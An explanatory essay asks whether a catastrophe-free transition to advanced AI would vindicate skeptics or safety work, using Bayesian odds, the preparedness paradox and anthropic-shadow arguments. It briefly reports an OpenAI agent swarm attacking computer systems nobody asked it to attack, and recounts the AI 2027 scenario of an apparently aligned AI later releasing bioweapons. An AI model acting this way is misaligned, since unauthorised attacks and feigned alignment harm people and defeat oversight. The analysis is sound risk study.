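# Would an uneventful transition to advanced AI vindicate skeptics or safety work?

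## The question and the people on each side of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may soon outperform people at most mental work. Some researchers, including several who run the companies building it, warn that such systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others think the chance of that is tiny. If the technology arrives and no catastrophe follows, the doubters can say the danger was always small, while those who warned of it can say the world prevented a disaster by heeding them. Both accounts fit the outcome, and the one the public believes will affect whose advice governments take next time and what research they fund.

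In this dispute, skeptics are people who thought, before the outcome was known, that the chance of an AI catastrophe was very small, and warners are people who thought it was large enough to call for special effort. Views adopted afterward don't count, because anyone can hold either one once the outcome is known.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent about three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million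 people overnight. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

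A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and had been advancing drastically faster as a result since roughly that summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, one of several such incidents that year. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could turn the whole internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

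The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself and noted that the man proposing a slower race was winning it. Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims made for AI, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. His central objection was that he had never seen a sophisticated account of how machines would kill every human, even if they were superintelligent and wanted to take over. In October, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

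Many of those replying suspected that warnings of catastrophe were a way to sell AI by making it seem powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had given up his equity in Anthropic to leave, which is evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered the charge more broadly by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey makes a corporate plot hard to believe, but the probabilities are personal guesses about something without precedent.

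The public moved too. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cited a poll from the week of the resignation in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. (Critics have accused the polling firm, which is aligned with the Democrats, of asking leading questions about AI.)

### What would count as an uneventful transition

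In an uneventful transition, AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work arrives and spreads without causing a catastrophe, though smaller incidents may occur.

The first half of that definition excludes many cases. For example, if AI progress stalls in 2028 and the following decade is calm, no transition has happened, and we learn little from the calm about what more capable systems would have done.

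The second half needs a line between an incident and a catastrophe. Extinction is plainly a catastrophe, and the OpenAI swarm, which hurt nobody, was an incident. Amodei's botnet falls in between, because he imagined it doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but most people would survive it and remain in charge. Deliberate misuse is even harder to classify. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen that killed several million people, both Amodei and Franzen could claim to have seen it coming. Amodei lists AI-assisted bioterrorism among the dangers he warns of. Franzen doubts that AI will exterminate anyone on its own initiative, but he considers people using it to kill other people a much higher risk.

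A transition could reasonably be called uneventful unless AI causes millions of deaths or a lasting loss of human control over society, whether it acts on its own or on someone's orders. By that standard, the pathogen would rule out an uneventful transition and the botnet wouldn't, though the botnet would still count against the claim that AI is harmless. Other standards are defensible, but it matters more that both sides agree on one before the outcome is known, because afterwards skeptics will be tempted to classify a mass killing as ordinary crime, and people who warned of disaster to call an expensive outage a catastrophe.

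Another question is when anyone can declare the transition over. *AI 2027* shows why this is difficult. Alexander wrote the scenario with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published it in April 2025. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), a skeptic of such stories, retells its darker ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In that ending, alignment looks solved, most diseases have cures, poverty ends, and the Dow Jones index passes one million. Then, in mid-2030, the AI releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. An observer in that world who declared the transition uneventful in 2029 would have been wrong despite having excellent evidence.

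Taken to its limit, this reasoning means that people who warn of betrayal by AI never have to concede anything, because the betrayal may always be a year away. Forecasts with dates avoid this problem. Hubinger's decade ends in September 2036, and Coxon's warning that many AI developers fear extinction "by the end of the decade" has an earlier deadline. The transition as a whole has no such date. A fair test might be that AI which outperforms people has been in wide use for years, has had real opportunities to do great harm, and has behaved well by some check that doesn't rely on the AI's own reports. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and nobody can promise that it will be met.

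### Four explanations of a quiet outcome

Precautions are everything people do that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, whatever their motive, including ordinary product testing and regulation. Safety work is the subset of precautions that people take in order to prevent such a catastrophe. The unmitigated risk is the chance of catastrophe if nobody took any precautions.

If the transition is uneventful, there are four candidate explanations:

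1. Low risk. The unmitigated risk was small. Careless developers would have got away with it.
2. Safety work. The danger was real, and people who set out to prevent a catastrophe prevented one.
3. Ordinary precautions. The danger was real, and commercial, legal and engineering habits dealt with it. Companies tested their models because customers leave products that misbehave, insurers and courts punished recklessness, and network engineers patched holes that they would have patched anyway.
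4. Luck. A substantial risk remained after all of this, and the bad outcome happened not to occur.

These can all be true together. The risk the world faces is the unmitigated risk minus whatever safety work and ordinary precautions remove, and unless the remainder is zero, luck plays some part in every quiet outcome. Safety work and ordinary precautions are also hard to separate in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to spread good practice. When a recruit joins because of a responsible policy, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the policy. A measure that began as safety work thus becomes, for competitors, a way to keep staff. Similarly, alignment training exists partly to prevent disaster, but it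 also made chatbots fit to sell.

When people state a probability of catastrophe, they usually take into account the precautions they expect. A skeptic may therefore think the risk would be high without precautions and still expect no catastrophe, reasoning that companies will take precautions because they don't want to kill their customers. If ordinary precautions turn out to explain an uneventful transition, that skeptic was right. A warner who said the same precautions would fall short was wrong about that, but right that the hazard existed.

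As of September 2026, the safety-work explanation had an obvious gap. Marcus wrote that none of the safety research sponsored by "Doomers" had produced a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem. Hubinger, who works in the field and disagrees with Marcus about nearly everything else, said there was no plan. If no catastrophe occurs while this remains true, safety work can be credited with partial measures, caught failures and time gained, but not with solving alignment.

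### Kinds of skeptic, kinds of warner

Some skeptics doubted that advanced AI was near, or that the idea made sense. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, granted that the dangers of AI are real but suggested that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. He also argued that an intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can gain knowledge only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied with a list of Pinker's earlier doubts about progress, beginning in 2019. In 2022, when GPT-3 failed at simple sums, Pinker guessed that larger models would still have such failures. GPT-4 could add, and by the time of Alexander's letter an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier-Stokes, a famous open problem about the flow of fluids. An uneventful transition would not vindicate this kind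 of skeptic, because advanced AI would still have arrived.

Others accept that capable AI is coming but expect its effects to come slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

Other skeptics think alignment will be easy. Franzen believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. An uneventful transition would support his view only if AI systems turned out benign without much special effort, and it would count against his view if developers had to work hard to make them benign.

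The remaining group trusts institutions, and people generally, to cope. Franzen partly belongs to this group too, since he expects humanity to fight back with the help of other AIs of comparable power. So does Marcus, who complains that doomers keep underestimating humanity. He doubts that a hostile machine would drive humans extinct, but someone could share that doubt and still fear a great deal of lesser harm.

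Those who warn of danger from AI differ at least as much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Taken literally, that title rules out an uneventful transition to superintelligence. Such a transition would count more heavily against the view that doom is nearly certain than against any other position.

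Amodei holds that AI threatens disaster unless people act. In his November essay, he writes that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of ruin. On this view, a quiet outcome is what we should expect from good choices, so whether it supports his warning depends on whether people made them. If companies raced ahead, ignored the advice and nothing happened, people who warn as Amodei does would have to explain why.

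Hubinger and Alexander simply give a probability. Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, which makes survival two to four times as likely as extinction, so he expects a quiet outcome. Hubinger's "more than 10%" sets no upper limit, but he too may well expect to be alive in 2036. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". Critics who plan to treat a quiet outcome as proof that these people were wrong have misread the forecasts. A quiet outcome should still shift opinion somewhat, by an amount that depends on the probabilities each side started with.

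### "AI as Normal Technology" and the reply

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They think it may transform the economy and that people will stay in control of it as it does. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat AI. They later had to explain, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

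They distinguish the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the development of products and the adoption of those products by people and firms. These stages move at different speeds, and society feels the effects only after the last one, so progress in a laboratory can be rapid even if change outside it takes decades. As evidence, they reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individual behavior, such as judging who will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, in large part because of safety concerns. For example, one tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. They also noted that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

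They class the danger of a catastrophically misaligned AI as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research might settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the matter. They think probabilities of AI doom are too poorly grounded to use in policy, because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to derive them from. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb surprises of any kind, and argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate the market and make things worse if AI does prove normal.

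In its reply, the AI Futures Project argued that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious ones. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking the hospital. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures don't really conflict with the working-hours figure. A doctor can consult a chatbot every day and still make the decision, so the share of people who use a tool is weak evidence of how much authority they have given it.

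The reply was stronger on speculative risk, where it argued that deep uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as though one were certain of safety. Nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk, has no agreed probability either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the spread of Covid-19 while others refused to because they thought too many assumptions were unproven. The argument holds even though, as the AI Futures Project admits, it picked Covid-19 as a case where the alarm was justified, and the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 was one where it wasn't.

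The crux of the dispute is recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a self-improving loop within two to ten years and to come out of it able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say it cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI research to be automated gradually. Amodei's report that the loop is "starting to happen" across the industry favors the AI Futures Project on timing, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that the resulting systems would spread more slowly through hospitals, courts and factories.

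The two teams want many of the same rules, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and the AI Futures Project calls its opponents "maybe 75% allies". This overlap makes a quiet outcome harder to interpret. If an incident-reporting law averted a disaster, one supporter could credit an ordinary precaution and another could credit safety work. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their own claim. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, but they write "We do not know" about what follows it, so they have not predicted that the later stage will be calm.

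### Warnings that defeat themselves

Unlike a rain forecast, a warning about AI can change what it describes, because the people who hear it may act. A warning is self-defeating if it causes the response that prevents what it warned of. Such warnings are a type of self-defeating prophecy, a term that reverses "self-fulfilling prophecy", which the sociologist Robert Merton coined in 1948. The pattern is far older than the term. In the Bible, Jonah runs away rather than announce the destruction of Nineveh, because he fears the inhabitants will repent and God will spare them. He eventually delivers the message, the inhabitants repent, and God spares the city.

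For AI, the claim holds only if the warning produces a response and the response prevents a catastrophe. Some responses are already documented. By November 2026, Anthropic had begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September, a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry, and the White House had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. How much of this was caused by the September warnings, rather than by the incidents that prompted them, is debatable. Whether the response prevents a catastrophe cannot be observed, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

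The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger small in hindsight because preparation kept the damage small. If health officials catch an outbreak early and contain it, there are no mass deaths to show that the effort was worthwhile, and the next budget suffers. People have made the same point about the Year 2000 computer bug. The phrase dates from at least 1949, when General Omar Bradley used it before a congressional subcommittee to mean that the country needed a ready army but could go bankrupt paying for one. Today's meaning became common during the Covid-19 pandemic.

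During that pandemic many people mistakenly called it the "prevention paradox", and some still do. The name belongs to an observation that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose published in 1981: most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many of them. For instance, the chance of having a baby with Down syndrome rises with the mother's age, yet most such babies have younger mothers. Rose's paradox is about where cases come from and has no bearing on whether a danger that failed to appear was ever real.

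Warners should be careful with the preparedness paradox, because invoking it assumes that preparation prevented the harm. When David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claims that the doomers were wrong, he may be mistaking successful precautions for the absence of danger, or he may be correct. To show that he has made this mistake, a warner needs independent evidence that the danger existed and that precautions removed it.

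## How much a quiet outcome should change anyone's mind

Two people who disagree about a danger can still agree on a rule for learning from what happens. The standard one is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. If someone thinks one explanation is three times as probable as another, the odds are 3 to 1. If one of the two must be true, their probabilities are 75% and 25%. Even odds are 1 to 1, or 50% each.

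Evidence changes the odds by multiplication. *Bayes’ rule*, a text from the University of Dundee, gives the relation for two explanations, A and B:

posterior odds of A to B = likelihood ratio × prior odds of A to B

The prior odds are what someone believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their mind, however dramatic the evidence is.

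The "likelihood" of an explanation is how strongly it predicts the evidence, not how probable the explanation is. The term is confusing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls it "unfortunate, but now unavoidable". A skeptic who gave a quiet outcome a 99% chance might conclude, after seeing one, that their view has a 99% chance of being right. This confuses the two quantities, and the error can be large.

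### An invented example

Suppose there are only two possible explanations. Under L (for low), the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% with or without precautions. Under H (for high), it is 80% without precautions and 20% with them. An observer at first considers L and H equally likely. The world then takes precautions, and the transition is uneventful.

This outcome had a probability of 99% under L and 80% under H. The likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 80, or about 1.24, so even odds become 1.24 to 1 in favor of L, and the probability of L rises from 50% to 55%.

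Counting imaginary worlds gives the same answer. Suppose L is true in 100 worlds and H is true in another 100, and people take precautions in all of them. The transition is quiet in 99 of the L worlds and 80 of the H worlds, so 99 of the 179 quiet worlds, or 55%, are L worlds.

The observer has barely moved. The statistician I. J. Good estimated that the smallest change of belief people notice in everyday life is roughly the step from even odds to 5 to 4, and this one falls just short of it. The same quiet outcome can be much stronger evidence, though, if people took no precautions or if the rival view was more extreme:

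| What L is up against | Chance of quiet under L | Chance of quiet under the rival | Likelihood ratio | L afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, with precautions | 99% | 80% | 1.24 | 55% |
| H, without precautions | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 83% |
| A warner who said 95% whatever anyone did | 99% | 5% | 19.8 | 95% |

How strongly a quiet transition favors a skeptic over a warner depends almost entirely on the chance of survival the warner gave. A skeptic who gave survival a 99.9% chance would hardly do better than one who gave it 99%. But each time the warner's figure is halved, the ratio of the skeptic's figure to the warner's doubles. If the warner gave survival no chance at all, the ratio would be infinite, and a single quiet transition would refute them.

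A quiet outcome favors skeptics somewhat if they gave it a higher probability than warners did. Warners may be able to explain the quiet, but they can't count it as evidence for their warning. Support for the warning has to come from other evidence, such as a record of problems the precautions caught.

The proviso matters for Amodei's view that good choices can make the risk very small. If he means as small as 1%, then he and L predict the same risk after good choices, so the ratio is 1 and a quiet outcome favors neither. A skeptic who accepts H's 80% but trusts ordinary commercial caution to reduce it to 1% makes the same prediction. A quiet outcome could not settle the disagreement between Amodei and this skeptic about whose precautions reduced the risk.

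Warners should also be consistent in how they use the first two rows of the table. A warner who calls the precautions feeble throughout the transition is in effect saying that the risk is still close to 80%. If nothing happens, that warner can't then claim that the precautions were fairly good and the risk was only 20%. Unless the safety work improves, a quiet outcome would therefore count more against Coxon and Hubinger, who both described the work of 2026 as inadequate, than against someone who praised it.

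The observer's starting point matters too. Someone who began with only 10% for L should end at 12% after a quiet transition with precautions, and someone who began with 90% should end at 92%. Both have followed the rule correctly, but they are still far apart. Moving an undecided observer to 95% for L would take about 14 independent quiet transitions, each with the same precautions, and we get only one.

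### Small risk, prevention and luck

After the quiet outcome in the first row, H still has a probability of 45%. That includes worlds where precautions prevented disaster and worlds that would have been fine without them.

Without precautions, only 20 of the 100 H worlds would have had a quiet transition. With precautions, 80 did, so precautions prevented a catastrophe in 60 worlds, and the other 20 quiet ones would have been quiet anyway. Across all 179 quiet worlds, the probability is 55% that the risk was small, 34% that precautions prevented a catastrophe, and 11% that the danger was high and the world was lucky.

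The precautions stopped disaster in only 60 of the 80 H worlds where it was coming, so people in a saved world shouldn't assume that their precautions were bound to work. The 34% also covers all precautions together and doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The split assumes that precautions never cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this kind of assumption monotonicity. They study the probability that an event would not have occurred without a supposed cause, given that both occurred. Epidemiologists ask this about an exposure and a disease, and courts ask it about a defendant's conduct and an injury. Here the supposed cause is the precautions and the event is the quiet outcome. If H is true, the probability is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

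Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk, because the exposure then more probably than not caused the injury. Under H, precautions quadruple the chance of a quiet outcome, so a court that applied this test and was certain of H would credit them. Our observer isn't certain of H, and so assigns prevention a probability of only 34%.

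Precautions could backfire. A careful company might pause and let a reckless one take the lead, or a rule that keeps powerful AI in a few hands might make things worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Oddly, allowing for this raises the share of quiet outcomes that precautions explain. Suppose that H is true and that precautions caused 5 of the 20 catastrophes. Those 5 worlds would have been quiet without precautions, so only 15 of the quiet worlds would have been quiet anyway, and precautions must have prevented catastrophe in the other 65. The probability of prevention rises to 36%, and the probability of luck falls to 8%. Tian and Pearl prove that, without monotonicity, simple subtraction gives only a lower bound. In this example, the true probability of prevention could be anywhere from 34% to about 45%.

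None of this helps much unless the 80% and the 20% are roughly right. In medicine, researchers can estimate such figures by comparing people who took a drug with people who didn't. Even then they have to worry about confounding, where something else affects both the treatment and the result. For example, if AI companies test their most dangerous models hardest, a simple comparison might show more accidents among the well-tested models and make testing look useless. The transition as a whole happens only once, with or without a given set of precautions, so there is nothing to compare it with, and the 80% is someone's judgment, which a skeptic can reject.

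### The forecasts people have made

Real forecasts lead to much the same result as the invented ones. In a 2023 exercise that brought together people on both sides, the median member of the concerned group ended with a 20% chance that AI would cause extinction or an irrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median skeptic ended with 0.12%. The first figure is about 167 times the second, but the corresponding chances of avoiding such a catastrophe are much closer, at 80% and 99.88%. If humanity reaches 2100 without one, the likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.25 in the skeptics' favor, and an observer who starts at even odds between the two groups moves to about 55.5% for the skeptics.

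Survival would do little to settle this large disagreement because both groups thought it was more likely than catastrophe. But a catastrophe would move the odds from even to 167 to 1 in favor of the concerned group, and the probability that the skeptics are right would fall from 50% to 0.6%.

Under Bayes' rule, observers can't expect evidence to move their view in a particular direction on average, because if they did, they should have moved already. A likely small shift toward the skeptics after a quiet transition must therefore be balanced by an unlikely large shift toward the warners after a bad one. Skeptics who expect a quiet transition to prove them right are expecting a large shift from the outcome that both sides thought more likely.

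A quiet outcome would be still weaker evidence if it were judged early. If the concerned group's 20% risk were spread evenly from 2023 to 2100, a safe arrival in 2036 would move an undecided observer from 50% to about 51% for the skeptics. But few people who warn about AI think the risk is spread evenly. Many expect most of it to come when AI first overtakes people, and if that moment passes in the 2030s, most of the evidence will have arrived by then. The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the danger they described has already had a chance to appear, and the number of years elapsed is a poor measure of that.

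### "90 percent right"

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) complained in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that forecasts like these make it too easy for people who warn of disaster to avoid admitting error. He observed that some people now give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. If we are still here in ten years, he expects that few people will even notice, and that any AI alarmists who haven't moved on to another predicted catastrophe will be able to claim they were "90 percent right".

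Mueller thinks today's alarmists have been "more cagey" than Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations. Morgenthau wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a strategic nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could be done to prevent it. He lost credibility for that claim as the years passed.

If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, a skeptic gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen, the skeptic did slightly better, having given the actual outcome 99% rather than 90%. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, which takes an undecided observer from 50% to 52% confidence in the skeptic's view. The forecaster would be wrong to boast of being 90% right, just as someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads isn't half right when it lands tails.

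Mueller is right that the forecaster risks very little, because a single 10% forecast is barely testable. Hubinger's forecast has no upper limit, so it is even harder to test. That doesn't mean he was being evasive. If he thinks the chance is somewhat above 10%, an honest statement of his view will sound evasive to anyone who wants a prediction that can fail, and he could satisfy them only by claiming more confidence than he has. Morgenthau's version was easier to refute but turned out to be much worse.

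A larger set of forecasts would be a better test. Suppose people issue ten warnings about ten unrelated dangers, each giving a 10% chance of disaster, and they are exactly right about the odds. There is a 35% chance that all ten will end quietly, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. If the true chance of each disaster were 1%, all ten would end quietly 90% of the time. After ten quiet outcomes, an observer who began undecided between the two figures should therefore give the lower one a 72% probability, which is some evidence against the warnings but not a refutation. It would take 29 such warnings for the chance of all of them ending quietly to fall below 5%, assuming the 10% figure is right.

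Mueller lists failed prophecies that might seem to supply the numbers. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close at hand, and the diplomat Joseph Grew thought a future war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in this world. In 1982 a best-seller, *The Fate of the Earth*, presented a choice between abolishing nuclear weapons and sinking into a "final coma". Later alarms were about Japan, China and international terrorism.

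The list has several weaknesses as a test of people who say 10%. Most of these prophets were nearly certain, so their failure is strong evidence against near-certain predictions but only slight evidence against Hubinger's. Their predictions were also not independent. Grew, Morgenthau and *The Fate of the Earth* all warned of a great-power war in the same half-century, so the absence of that war is only one quiet outcome. And Mueller chose his examples because they failed. Measuring how often alarms are false would require a list chosen without regard to how they ended, including alarms about dangers that did arrive.

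Mueller's own explanation for why nuclear weapons went unused could also support the people who warned about them. He thinks a *New York Times* editorial was essentially right that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. But a society has to be worried before it decides to restrain anything. If restraint kept nuclear weapons unused, the risk without it may have been high, and some of the people on the list may have helped to lower it. However, Mueller also says the international system proved quite stable, which suggests that the danger was smaller than people thought. His essay leaves room for both explanations, which have different lessons for AI.

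### Nobody records an extinction

All the calculations so far treat survival as ordinary evidence. One objection is that if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to update their beliefs. Only people for whom the transition went well could ever look back on it, so they may learn nothing from the fact that it did.

In *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, Grace Kind (2025) imagines two civilizations that face asteroids. Civilization A spends heavily on detecting and deflecting them, occasionally deflects one, and judges its strategy a success. Civilization B spends nothing. If no asteroid comes, it also judges its strategy a success. If one does come, B goes extinct and no one is left to judge the strategy, so neglect is only ever judged a success. Kind calls this an "anti-preparedness paradox", because a failure to prepare makes the danger look smaller, and concludes that we should be highly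 skeptical of neglectful strategies toward threats of extinction.

Kind is right about the reviews, but the invented example can test how far they should mislead a careful survivor. If none of the 100 L worlds and 100 H worlds takes precautions, and every catastrophe is an extinction, 99 L worlds and 20 H worlds survive. Reasoning by Bayes' rule from even odds, each of these 119 civilizations will conclude that there is an 83% chance the risk was small all along. The risk was in fact small in 99 of the 119, or 83%, so survivors as a group have the right level of confidence, even though the 20 in H worlds have drawn the wrong conclusion and the 80 civilizations that could have corrected them are extinct.

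People in Civilization B would be wrong to jump from 83% to certainty. Their only evidence is their own survival, so they also know less than people in Civilization A, who have seen asteroids coming and have some idea how often they come.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes a stronger version of the objection. It argues that if we estimate the frequency of catastrophes from history, we will systematically underestimate those that could have prevented us from existing. "Anthropic" refers to the effect of our own existence on what we can observe, and "shadow" refers to the events that no observer can see as a result.

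Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a volcanic eruption like the one at Toba, in Indonesia, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. In 100 possible histories, 50 have an eruption, and humans survive in only 5 of those. They also survive in the 50 without one. Humans therefore survive in 55 histories, and only 5 of these, or 9%, include an eruption. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the larger this factor becomes, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

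Ćirković and colleagues apply this to particle accelerators. Physicists had argued that high-energy collisions can't destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays have been producing more violent ones for about 4.5 billion years and the Earth is still here. Ćirković and colleagues don't find this reassuring, since nobody could have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had raised the same objection in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* and looked for a way around it. If catastrophes that sterilize planets were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare.

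If the shadow argument is sound, much of the arithmetic above is wrong. Someone who survived an AI transition without precautions could not raise their probability for L from 50% to 83%, because survival would not be evidence about the risk of extinction. Skeptics would lose even the small support that a quiet outcome normally gives them.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument that our survival is weak evidence about past risks because we could not have observed our own extinction. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had other evidence. He compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing about it. A researcher who picks ten young people on the diet at random and finds that they all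 live to 100 learns a lot, because they were chosen before anyone knew how long they would live. People who write down forecasts now and wait to see what happens are more like the second group.

Thomas argues through a series of cases that extinction is no exception. In the first, Jacob tosses a coin many times and sensibly estimates its bias from the proportion of heads. Suppose he also has a dog that sometimes barks at heads, but it never barks during these tosses. Once he has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from its silence. Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth's past, is in the same position, with eruptions in place of heads and extinction in place of barking, so she should also trust the observed frequency. Jack lives on Earth, so unlike Jill, he would not exist if an eruption had killed everyone. But they know the same facts about the Earth's history,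 and differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

A calculation with the same figures helps show what is wrong with the factor of 5.5. Suppose the record covers 22 periods of a million years each and contains two eruptions, a frequency of one in 11. Under one theory, the true chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11, and under another it is one in two.

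Among people who have survived, two eruptions in 22 periods are about 15 times as probable if the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two as if it is one in 11. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed, in which survivors on a dangerous planet see an unusually calm past. But the chance of surviving all 22 periods is only about two in a million at the higher figure, compared with about 15% at the lower one. Survival therefore favors the lower figure by roughly 79,000 to 1, and the two effects together favor it by about 5,000 to 1. The best estimate is the observed frequency, just as it would be for a coin. Thomas describes ignoring the chance of survival as base-rate neglect, the error of reading evidence without considering how probable the explanation was to begin with.

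Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). He argued that although survivors may underestimate the frequency of catastrophes on average, it doesn't follow that they should raise their estimates. They need only consider how probable their evidence is under each possible frequency.

Thomas concedes that the argument depends on when people should match their beliefs to known chances, which philosophers dispute. On some theories, learning which person you are is evidence about how many people there are, which depends on whether anything has killed them. Jill's case could then differ from Jacob's. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about coins shouldn't depend on how a coin toss might later affect the size of the population. That seems right, so defenders of the shadow need to explain why Jack and Jill should disagree.

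The anthropic shadow matters less for AI than one might expect. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards, and they noted that we can learn little from deep history about dangers that people create. Some AI catastrophes would also leave plenty of observers. An engineered pathogen that killed several million people would leave billions to record it, so the absence of such an event is ordinary evidence under any theory of anthropic reasoning.

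Survivorship does affect arguments that appeal to a track record. Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed has failed, but however dangerous the past was, nobody would be left to observe a correct one. The number of failed predictions therefore adds nothing to the fact that we are still here. This doesn't apply to most of Mueller's examples, though. The third world war that Morgenthau predicted would very probably have left survivors who could confirm he was right.

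## How the same dispute went after Y2K and three other feared disasters

The dispute over the Year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, closely resembles the one over AI, and it has never been settled. Experts warned for years that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the date passed with little trouble. According to Scientific American's *Y2What?*, visitors to doomsday websites were soon asking how media hype had fooled them, while officials insisted that they had averted a real problem.

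### The fault and the repairs

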